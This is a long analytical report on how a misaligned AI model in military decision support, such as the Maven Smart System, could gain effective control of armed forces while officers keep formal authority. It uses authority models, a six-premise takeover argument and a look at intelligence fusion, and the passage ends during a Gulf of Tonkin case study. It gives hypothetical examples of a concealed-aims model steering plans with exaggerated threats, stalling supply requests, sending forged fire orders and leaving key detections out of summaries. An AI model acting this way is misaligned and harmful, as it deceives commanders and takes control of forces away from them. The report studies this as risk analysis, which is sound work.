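# Automated military command and decision support as a route to AI control of a national military

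## How a military decides, and where AI now sits in it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to combine intelligence reports, pick out targets, compare plans and keep track of supplies. In nearly all of this work, the software advises and an officer decides. Whether a model that only advises could still come to control an army, while its officers keep their posts and sign the orders, depends on how a military makes decisions and which parts of that work it has handed to software.

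### The chain of command and the staff

*Command and control* is the authority commanders hold over their forces, together with the people, procedures and networks through which they exercise it. In the United States the chain starts with the president, who gives orders through the secretary of defense to the heads of the combatant commands. Each combatant command covers a region, such as the Middle East, or a function, such as transport. Its commander assigns missions to subordinate land, sea and air headquarters, which divide them among their own formations, and so on down to the company of soldiers or the aircrew that carries them out. The Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip these forces but do not direct them in war. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the president but commands no combat forces. Other states arrange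 the top of the chain differently, though almost all have several layers of headquarters between the political leader and the unit.

Each of those headquarters has a staff, with sections for intelligence, current operations, logistics, future plans, personnel and communications. US Army doctrine sets out how a staff turns a mission into an order. The staff first works out what the mission requires and what forces, time and ground are available. It then drafts several *courses of action*, or candidate plans, plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses, compares the results and recommends a plan. The commander approves a plan, changes it or tells the staff to do more work. Once the staff has written the order, each subordinate headquarters begins the same procedure for its own part of the mission.

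The commander of a theatre of war cannot read all the raw reports that reach a large headquarters in a day, and instead sees a map, a summary and a short list of plans prepared by more junior staff. This gives the staff considerable influence, though they have no right to command. Most of the work that armed forces are now passing to AI is staff work.

### Targets, advice and autonomous weapons

Strikes follow their own procedure, the *targeting cycle*, which runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. For a target that may soon move, US doctrine names six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For example, an analyst notices what may be a missile launcher in drone video. Others fix its position and confirm what it is, and a sensor keeps following it. The headquarters picks an aircraft or artillery battery that can reach it in time, estimates the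 harm to civilians, gets legal advice and asks whoever has the authority to approve the strike. A crew fires, and analysts study new images to assess the damage. For a fixed target such as a bridge or a bunker, staffs work through the same questions over days or months.

*Decision support* is software that analyses, recommends or plans while a person formally decides. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on would qualify. Software that finds the same radar, puts it at the top of a list and proposes a weapon is decision support, provided a person gives the order. The distinction depends on who takes the last step, not on how much the software influenced the decision, so a force with no autonomous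 weapons could still depend heavily on AI.

A *misaligned model* is an AI model that pursues objectives its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment differs from error because a misaligned model may do its visible work very well while pursuing other objectives.

### Maven Smart System

Armed forces have put several kinds of AI software at many points in the chain, most visibly in the United States, where the main platform is the Maven Smart System. There is no public evidence that a single AI system commands any national force.

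The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied the early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives a detailed public account of the platform that grew out of the project. The account draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, so a fair part of it rests on the vendor's own description.

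Maven began with *intelligence fusion*, which means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts had previously consulted several disconnected systems, sometimes working from printouts. Now computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target, and human analysts check the labels. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, has estimated that his people once spent 3 percent of their time analysing data and 97 percent assembling it, which is the part of the job the software took over.

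The user can then do much of the targeting cycle on the same screen. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, the user selects a detected target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this had previously taken eight or nine systems. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The ratio may not hold in a war, where a real enemy could deceive the sensors or jam the network. Even a far smaller saving would mean that software now does a lot of what staff officers used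 to do.

AI began to help with planning later, with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that these models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Palantir's documents list a tool that gives users interactive assistants with access to their organisation's information. There is less public evidence of actual use. Palantir's best-known demonstration, from 2023, showed an invented scenario with functions that the company still planned to build. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) lists an "Agent Network" with Indo-Pacific Command among its projects. An agent is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Anthropic's model Claude has powered Maven's language functions, but a dispute between the company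 and the Pentagon put that arrangement in doubt in 2026.

These components carry different risks. A vehicle detector can miss a truck or mistake a bus for one, but it is hard to see what it would mean for it to have an aim of its own. Misalignment is mainly a concern with the language models, which take instructions in ordinary words, draft plans and, when used as agents, carry them out.

Maven has also moved beyond intelligence and strikes. In September 2026 Stanley said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the newer uses he named in the same speech were logistics, the supply chain, force readiness, budget data, and modelling and simulation. He added that the 2026 war with Iran had shown that the department needed better information about its own munitions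 stocks. But two weeks later he told a conference that the department was "really good" at tactical uses and not good at connecting its supply and logistics data back to procurement. On that evidence, Maven has only begun to spread into logistics, and commanders depend on it far more for targets than for fuel or spare parts.

### How many people use it

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. By March 2026 every combatant command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Joint Staff and parts of the intelligence agencies use it too.

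The latest user counts for the Maven Smart System come from James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that he put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, and that he connected the rise with the Iran war. Palantir, the vendor, claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. Starting from the roughly 20,000 users that press reports gave for May 2025, that rate would produce about 50,000 in January 2026 and about 125,000 in September, which is close to Mazol's figures. But both Mazol and Palantir have an interest in showing growth, and neither has explained what counts as a user, so the totals may count someone who opens the map once a month the same as someone who nominates targets all day.

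On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make Maven a *program of record*, which gives a system its own lasting place in the defence budget. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing strikes. Both systems support a plan to link sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the services and allied forces. That plan is some way from completion. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide it.

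The Marine Corps went furthest in opening access. Under a licence that took effect on 1 October 2026, personnel at any echelon of the commands it covers can hold Maven accounts on whichever networks they have permission to use, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. An anonymous source told her that this included secret and top secret networks. The Army plans to create an eight-hour course for operators and to add Maven to the core curriculum of its staff college (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). The staff college plan may matter more in the long run than the number of accounts, because officers who learn staff work on Maven may never have done it any other way.

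### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a separate portal for everyday office work, GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Some 3 million military and civilian staff have access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The two new assistants are cleared for controlled but unclassified information, and the department expects staff to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The department says that having several suppliers keeps it from depending on one.

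Every published user figure comes from officials, and the figures are hard to reconcile. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed a million unique users within two months of the launch. On 12 June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). At the end of August the department said that just over 1.7 million people had used the platform since its launch, according to MeriTalk. Almost nobody who signs up for a work tool uses it every day, so Michael was probably describing total users. In late September a top official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may explain the jump, or the department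 may have changed how it counts.

GenAI.mil gives no orders to forces, and its users mostly draft and search documents. It is still relevant because a military also depends on contracts, personnel files, supply requests and policy papers, and because its users now do more than ask it questions. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that by April 2026 staff were building their own agents on the platform, which the five services had adopted as their preferred system for such work.

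### Who runs the software

Maven began under the Pentagon's intelligence undersecretary. In 2022 the Biden administration split responsibility for it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the computer-vision models, and the CDAO, which paid for the licences. The CDAO was moved under the undersecretary for research and engineering in August 2025. The stated purpose of that move was to drive the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Feinberg's memo of March 2026 then gave the CDAO full responsibility for Maven. It also told the research and engineering office to take over as Maven's *authorizing official*, the role that formally accepts the security risk of running a system, according to a separate report by DefenseScoop (2026). The same office is therefore responsible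 both for spreading AI and for deciding whether Maven is secure enough to run.

In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The CDAO therefore became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, with its programs unchanged (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department, though a formal change would need an act of Congress. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities in general, and the office's new name does not reflect any such advance.

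Eleven days after the renaming, Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who was directing the Maven program, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. An anonymous source told her that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post and that several other senior positions were vacant. The office's website, which used to name more of its officials, now listed two. Without a confirmed director, Congress and the units that rely on Maven have no named person to answer for errors in the software, though vacancies are common during a reorganisation and the Pentagon may know who is in charge.

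### NATO and China

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and some members are also buying the system for their national forces. In late November 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million to give Maven to every command and service branch, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The Polish defence minister says the servers, encryption keys and data will stay in Polish hands, and his ministry says an authorised person will always decide whether to act. Outsiders cannot check either assurance because Poland has not published the contract, as Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir* points out. Clubic also reports that Denmark is said to have suspended talks on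 Maven and that the Dutch forces want a European alternative by 2028.

China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which the Communist Party's leader chairs. They publish little about the software in their headquarters, but their ambitions are easier to trace. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on Chinese military power described an operational concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which a network using big data and AI would find weak points in an opponent's forces for joint units to strike. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army's main research academy had adapted one of Meta's openly available Llama models into a tool for military intelligence and question answering. The tool was a research project, and there was no sign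 that units had adopted it. This evidence shows intentions and prototypes and is older than the American evidence, so it does not establish how much Chinese commanders rely on AI today.

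## Formal authority, real authority and effective control

A commander has the right to reject any plan her staff proposes, but she may not know enough to tell a good plan from a bad one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of this gap. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and actual influence over the decision *real authority*. Their examples are shareholders who have limited control over their board, executives who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, and a president who has real control over only a few of the executive branch's decisions. The people lower down gain influence because they know more about the decision than the people above them.

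### How information shifts authority

The model has a superior and a subordinate, who must choose one project from several or do nothing. At the start neither knows which projects are good. The superior investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability E; otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate also investigates, and succeeds with probability e. He then recommends a project.

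If the superior has the facts, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommended. If only he has them, she does best to approve his proposal, because some projects would be very bad for her and she cannot tell which, while the one he likes best is on average worth something to her. He then holds real authority without formal authority. This happens with probability (1 − E)e. If neither has the facts, they do nothing.

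Two sets of invented numbers show how much the balance can move:

| Outcome | Probability | E = 0.5, e = 0.8 | E = 0.05, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superior has the facts and decides | E | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Only the subordinate has them, and she approves his proposal | (1 − E)e | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Neither has them, and nothing happens | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.10 | 0.05 |

When E is 0.05 and e is 0.95, the subordinate settles about 95 percent of the decisions that lead to action, compared with 44 percent when E is 0.5 and e is 0.8. The superior has the same legal powers in both cases.

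Large organisations could not work unless superiors approved many proposals without checking them, and this need not do any harm. In the simplest version of the model, the superior and the subordinate prefer the same project with probability α, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. If α is 1, the subordinate always proposes what the superior would have chosen, so the superior loses nothing by signing.

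The superior also partly chooses E, since she decides how much effort to put into finding out. In the model, the return on extra checking is proportional to 1 − αe. With α at 0.9, that factor falls from 0.28 to about 0.15 as the adviser becomes better informed and e rises from 0.8 to 0.95. This roughly halves the value of checking his work, so a sensible commander will check less, and E will fall without any laziness on her part.

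Overload and urgency both weaken oversight, because a superior with many subordinates can give each of them less attention, and one who must decide quickly makes only a cursory check. A wartime headquarters has both problems. When the subordinates are software, their number may also grow much faster than the number of officers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of AI agents that one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error as an open research question.

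Aghion and Tirole also asked when a subordinate would help his superior become better informed. He gains from doing so only if β, the share of his own benefit that he can expect when she makes the choice, is greater than e. At e = 0.95, β would have to exceed 0.95, so a very well-informed subordinate does better to keep his superior uninformed even if their aims differ only slightly. They suggested, without working it out formally, that he might also delay a proposal she would dislike to give her less time to examine it, though the delay could make her suspicious.

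A human subordinate in the model works harder when his superior overrules him less, but what a language model can find out depends on its data, sensors and computing power. The incentive to withhold information applies only to a system that pursues its own aims. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) nevertheless applies the main result to AI, arguing that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

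An organisation can also choose not to give decisions to an AI. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans consider an AI whose choices match a superior's aims better than a human subordinate's do. Even then, a superior who wants the human to keep studying the problem is more likely to let the human decide, and to invest less in making the AI reliable. A military might likewise accept slower staff work so that its officers keep learning the facts for themselves.

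### When unchecked approval is reasonable

In the basic model, an uninformed superior always approves the subordinate's proposal, because Aghion and Tirole assume that his favourite project is worth something to her. But military plans can turn out far worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that when some proposals are harmful, an uninformed superior can still use her authority to demand information that rules those out. The extension that follows is this report's own.

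Suppose that a good proposal gains the commander B and a bad one loses her L, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. Suppose too that the adviser's proposals are good if he shares her aims and bad if he does not, and that she puts the chance that he shares them at p. Approving without a check is worth pB − (1 − p)L to her on average. That is positive only when

p > L / (B + L).

For B = 1 and L = 9, the officer needs to be more than 90 percent sure that a proposal is good before signing it unread. If a bad proposal would do only as much harm as a good one would do good, as might be true of an ordinary supply request, the threshold falls to 50 percent. She can therefore reasonably sign supply requests unread while refusing to sign strikes unread.

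The threshold falls if waiting is harmful. If doing nothing would lose her 4 because the enemy is attacking, it drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Even an imperfect check lowers the threshold. When waiting does no harm, a check that catches nine bad proposals out of ten and rejects no good ones lowers it from 0.9 to about 0.47.

All of this depends on what the commander believes about the AI's aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that the classic models assume the superior knows how far the subordinate's aims differ from hers, which is unrealistic for AI. Concealed misalignment can be described as a gap between the commander's estimate of the chance that the AI shares her aims and the true chance. If she reasons correctly but believes the chance is 0.99 when it is really 0.5, she expects each approval to gain her 0.9 on average, but it actually loses her an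 average of 4.

A good record does not necessarily correct that estimate. Good advice in exercises is weak evidence of shared aims, because a misaligned model that concealed its aims would give advice that was no worse. Ordinary errors are easier to deal with because they usually show up in routine work, where analysts can count them.

### Steering, blocking and directing

Real authority concerns decisions. *Effective control* is the ability to determine what armed forces do or fail to do, regardless of who holds formal authority. It has three degrees.

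*Steering* means shaping the choices that commanders make. For example, a headquarters asks a planning model for ways to retake a town. The model offers three plans, all of which strip the defences of a nearby port, and it exaggerates the minefields on the one route that would leave those defences in place. The commander chooses freely among the three plans and her brigades obey her, but whichever she chooses leaves the port undefended.

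*Blocking* means stopping forces from acting. For example, a commander orders shells sent to a corps under attack, but the model that manages the supply system keeps moving the request down the queue and lists the available trucks as under repair. The corps's guns run out of ammunition even though the order is still in force.

*Directing* means making forces act against their commanders' will. For example, a commander refuses to strike a bridge, but a model with access to the order network sends an artillery battery a correctly formatted order to fire on it, and the crew obeys.

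Steering has the fewest requirements, because commanders only have to rely on what the model gives them. It is also the hardest to notice, because every order comes from the right person and nobody disobeys. A missing convoy or a destroyed bridge, by contrast, prompts questions within hours. But a government determined to defend its capital would not agree to surrender it, whatever options the model presented. Bad plans might still cause it to lose the city.

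Control of a national military would also have to extend across many commands, last for some time, and cover matters on which commanders would object if they understood what was happening. A model that rigged one supply queue would do damage but would not control the military.

### The chief of staff

These definitions need to work for ordinary cases. For example, if a general has approved every recommendation of his chief of staff for two years, the definitions should settle whether the chief of staff controls the division.

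Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that the count needs a correction because subordinates stop proposing projects they know will be rejected. A general who never overrules his chief of staff may therefore still hold the real authority. He does if the chief of staff has learned to propose only what the general wants, or if the general studies each matter himself and happens to agree. The chief of staff holds it only if the general signs without knowing enough to object.

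Even then, the chief of staff can steer but not direct. He can perhaps block a little, by leaving a signed order in his tray until somebody asks about it. If the general says no, the brigades follow the general, who can also dismiss him the same day. Other colonels see the same reports and can bypass him. The chief of staff could not do much that the general would seriously oppose unless the general lost those protections.

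The better test is therefore what would happen if the adviser recommended something the commander would reject if she understood it. If the adviser were a human chief of staff, someone else in the headquarters would probably know enough to warn her, but if it were a model, that would depend on whether anyone else still had the information needed to do so.

### Meaningful human control and the loop

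Diplomats and campaigners have mostly discussed these questions using the term *meaningful human control*. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, including talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where it gained wide support without an agreed definition.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave "meaningful human control" a philosophical definition with two necessary conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must be in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

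Concealed misalignment violates something close to tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, as well as on what it has done. Similarly, a planning model could give good advice as long as its objectives and its commander's happened to favour the same plans.

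But meaningful human control and effective control can come apart. A system may meet the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of those of the officer using it. If a supplier's staff could alter the software's priorities without telling the military, people would still be in control of it, but they might not be the commanders. (Whether this would count as meaningful human control depends on whose reasons are relevant, which the definition leaves open.)

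The tracing condition can also fail without any AI gaining control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has meaningful control in that situation, and the weapon, which has no plan, fails in ways no one foresaw.

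Merel Ekelhof, who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, objected to the usual focus on the person who fires. She made an early version of her argument in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The post describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Staff at a higher headquarters have already chosen and vetted the target and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot flies to the release area and presses the switch when the aircraft's computer suggests the best moment. The pilot typically never sees the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. Article 36, a campaign group, holds that pressing a fire button when a computer indicates, without understanding or awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense.

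Ekelhof argues that control in such a mission is spread across the many people who chose, checked and approved the target. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, similarly considers the developers and the planner who authorised the weapon, as well as the operator.

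This is a better description of how armed forces work, and it also shows where the risk lies. If a model took over the work of the staff who vetted the compound, the pilot's job would not change. Distributing control among many people protects a military only as long as those people can find out the facts independently of one another.

The common labels *in the loop* and *on the loop* are even less useful. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until they approve, and on the loop if it acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The labels describe a person's place in a sequence of steps, but not what that person knows, who drew up the options, or how often a decision would have gone differently without them. In the model, an officer in the loop with E at 0.05 has far less real authority than an officer on the loop with E at 0.5, who watches a ship's defences on her own radar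 and has a working abort switch.

Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, sort military AI into five levels of autonomy in *Losing the Loop* (2026). They place the start of the problem at a low level, where software only orders the options but the framing begins to affect a commander's perception before she deliberates. They claim that early uses of AI in surveillance and reconnaissance have already narrowed options in this way before any human review, but they give no data. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, compares such a commander to a conductor who stays on the podium while others set the tempo and the score.

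However, relying heavily on machines does not by itself remove control. An essay at Just Security, a website on national security law, argues that a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range has meaningful human control, even though the decision rests entirely on information from sensors. That seems right as long as the sensors are accurate and have no stake in the outcome. The pilot's control would be much less clear if a misaligned model had chosen which aircraft to display.

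### The argument in six premises

The case that a misaligned model could come to control a national military can now be set out in full.

1. *The picture.* Commanders learn about the situation mainly through the model's output and cannot check it by other means in the time they have.
2. *The options.* The model writes or ranks the courses of action from which they choose.
3. *Approval.* Their approval rarely changes the outcome, and in particular it does not stop harmful proposals.
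4. *Execution.* Units or machines carry out the resulting orders, including orders that the commanders would oppose if they understood them.
5. *The model's aims.* The model is misaligned, conceals this, and uses its position to pursue its own objectives in enough headquarters to matter.
6. *Withdrawal.* The military cannot stop using the model, or replace it, before the damage is beyond repair.

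If all six hold, a misaligned model has effective control of the armed forces while officers keep their titles and signatures.

Premises 1 to 3 would give the model real authority over decisions, and premise 4 would turn that into control over forces. Steering requires only ordinary obedience under premise 4, because the orders come from the legitimate commander. A model that could write to the supply or order networks might block or direct forces without premises 1 to 3. Directing them would require crews or machines to act on orders that no commander gave, and blocking them would require a fault in the supply system that nobody managed to work around.

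Premise 5 separates AI control from mere dependence on AI. In *Computer says, “war”*, a study of how AI may affect decisions to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that language models only imitate judgment. They think the danger is that leaders will mistake this imitation for judgment and hand over responsibility for grave decisions. If they are right, premises 1 to 4 could all be true and a country could still end up in a disastrous war, but no machine would be in charge of its army. Their argument is about existing systems and leaves open whether later models could have aims that they conceal.

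The premises are also matters of degree, and each may hold in one headquarters and fail in another. They are not independent, because a staff that has stopped compiling its own picture of the situation will be worse at checking proposals and will find it harder to give up the software. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of holding, the conclusion would therefore be more likely than the roughly 26 percent that multiplying the chances gives.

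## Intelligence fusion: who selects what the commander sees

A commander can check a model's account of the battlefield only if she also receives information that the same software has not sorted. The premise about her picture of the battlefield therefore depends on what happens to a report between the sensor and her screen, and on what other information she receives.

### From sensor to screen

Suppose a drone films eight trucks parked under trees beside a river. Four of them carry sections of a floating bridge, which the enemy would need to attack across the water. At each step between the video and the commander, software can change what she sees without giving an order.

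The platform first converts the video from the drone's own format and attaches a time and place. If the software drops the feed, the riverbank looks empty, and few people would notice that one feed had stopped when well over a hundred sources supply the same map. Attaching the wrong time can make the trucks seem to have been there yesterday.

A computer-vision model then searches the frames for objects. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, while head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of the agency's year was how quickly it ran this step. Speed does not measure how many objects the model misses. Analysts who check the model's labels cannot catch a truck it failed to label, and they could not search the remaining imagery by hand. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review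 a single day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

The model also classifies what it finds. Maven's map marks potential targets with yellow boxes and outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to Tom's Hardware. If the model classifies the bridge carriers as ordinary trucks, all eight vehicles appear but none attracts attention. Context would help, because trucks hidden beside a river are more significant than trucks at a depot. But algorithms are still limited in reading context as human analysts do, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

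Each detection may then get a confidence score and a rank. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical case in which software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets for analysts, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. A lower score could move the trucks from the top of such a list to a page that nobody opens. The memo also warns that a model trained on a slightly wrong goal might favour minor targets because they are easy to confirm. This would distort the ranking even without any deception by the model.

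The information then appears on a map with layers and filters. In documents quoted by CSIS, Palantir promises users a "live, synchronized view" of the battlefield. A shared view stops neighbouring headquarters from working with contradictory maps, but a filter that hides parked vehicles could hide them from every headquarters at once.

Finally, a language model may turn the detections into text. Sean Batir, the former Maven official, said these models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. The commander might read that vehicle activity near the river is consistent with resupply. That summary could leave out the four vehicles that matter even if every detection behind it is accurate.

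A misaligned model would have the most room to act at this last step. Testers can score a vehicle detector against images that people have labelled. A summary is harder to score, because experts may disagree about what it should have included. An analyst could still open the video and find the bridge sections, but she would need a reason to doubt the summary.

### Intelligence with no human author

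Some NGA reports already reach senior officials without an analyst's involvement. According to a March 2026 Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, Whitworth said that Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commanders by June 2026.

The date is almost certainly a year late. The same words appear in an earlier Breaking Defense story, which is dated 5 June 2025 in a copy on Station HYPO, a blog about naval codebreaking. Whitworth was describing something the agency had already started. His successor took over in November 2025 and by 2026 was preparing a plan to make NGA an "AI first" organisation, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

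The practice had begun by mid-2025. Whitworth said the products went to combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president. Each carried a notice that no human hands had touched it, so that readers could judge the risk and ask questions. The agency would not release an image of the template. There is no public count of the products or description of their subjects, so they may be routine tallies of ships in port or something far more important.

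The notice is a useful safeguard because it lets readers know when no analyst has checked the text. But it applies only to reports produced entirely by machines. If an analyst writes two paragraphs about detections that software chose, the report has a human author, and readers may have no warning that the analyst never saw what the software left out.

### Fewer separate views

Cameron Stanley said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, Croxton reported. According to ExecutiveGov, the department wants a "golden thread" from sensor data to the decision. Stanley has good reason to want this. Under the old targeting arrangement, he said, people were "literally moving detections left and right" between systems, which is slow and produces copying errors.

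A person who carries a report from one system to another may notice that the two disagree. Older systems also had different faults, so an error in one did not automatically appear in the others. Replacing a system with Maven would remove a check if the old system had its own sensors or analysis, but some of the systems Maven replaced may only have shown the same data in another format.

In a simple example, a commander thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an attack is coming, or odds of 1:4. She has several sensors, each of which raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if an attack is coming and 20 percent of the time if it is not. An alarm is therefore four times as likely if the attack is real, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 4. Three such alarms raise the odds from 1:4 to 64:4, or 16:1, a probability of about 94 percent.

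Now suppose all three alarms come from one mistake in the fusion software, such as a misread image that reaches her by three routes. Together they provide only as much evidence as one alarm, so the odds are 4 to 4, and the probability is 50 percent.

| What the sensors report | Odds multiplied by | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 20% |
| One alarm | 4 | 50% |
| Three independent alarms | 64 | 94% |
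| Three alarms from one shared source | 4 | 50% |
| Three independent alarms, and three equally good sensors that stay silent | 1 | 20% |

The last row shows the effect of omission. A sensor is four times as likely to stay silent when no attack is coming as when one is, so three silences cancel three alarms. Software that displayed only the alarms would raise the commander's estimate from 20 to 94 percent without showing her anything false.

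Even a 10 percent chance that the three alarms share a source lowers the probability from 94 to about 83 percent, because one false alarm repeated three times is much more likely than three separate false alarms. Nuclear attack warning systems use more than one kind of sensor for this reason.

This kind of repetition could happen in practice. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven's detections feed into multiple other platforms. In May 2025 Whitworth said that more than 35 military tools gave access to them, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). An officer who sees the same vehicles in three of those tools may think she has three separate reports.

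### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

People have distorted an intelligence picture in much the same way. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. On the night of 4 August, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and Congress passed a resolution that gave him legal cover to expand the war.

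The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications to produce signals intelligence. Robert Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history written for the agency's own journal, concludes that there was no attack on 4 August. Hanyok found 122 relevant signals intelligence reports, but the NSA's official version had relied on 15. The agency left nearly 90 percent of the available signals intelligence about that day out of its post-attack summaries and its final report, a chronology finished in October 1964. The chronology used 6 of the 59 items that bore on the supposed attack, and only those six could suggest that North Vietnam had aggressive intentions. The 53 omitted items included evidence that the North Vietnamese navy was busy salvaging boats damaged on 2 August.

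Hanyok found no forged evidence or conspiracy. He thought staff believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever contradicted it, but he still judged that the summaries were "deliberately skewed to support the notion that there had been an attack".

An NSA translation did the most damage. According to Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, discussed the possibility that there had been no attack at about four o'clock that afternoon in Washington, and McNamara held back the strikes. About 90 minutes later, Sharp told him that he was now satisfied that there had been an attack. He had seen the translation, in which the North Vietnamese reported that they had "sacrificed" two ships.

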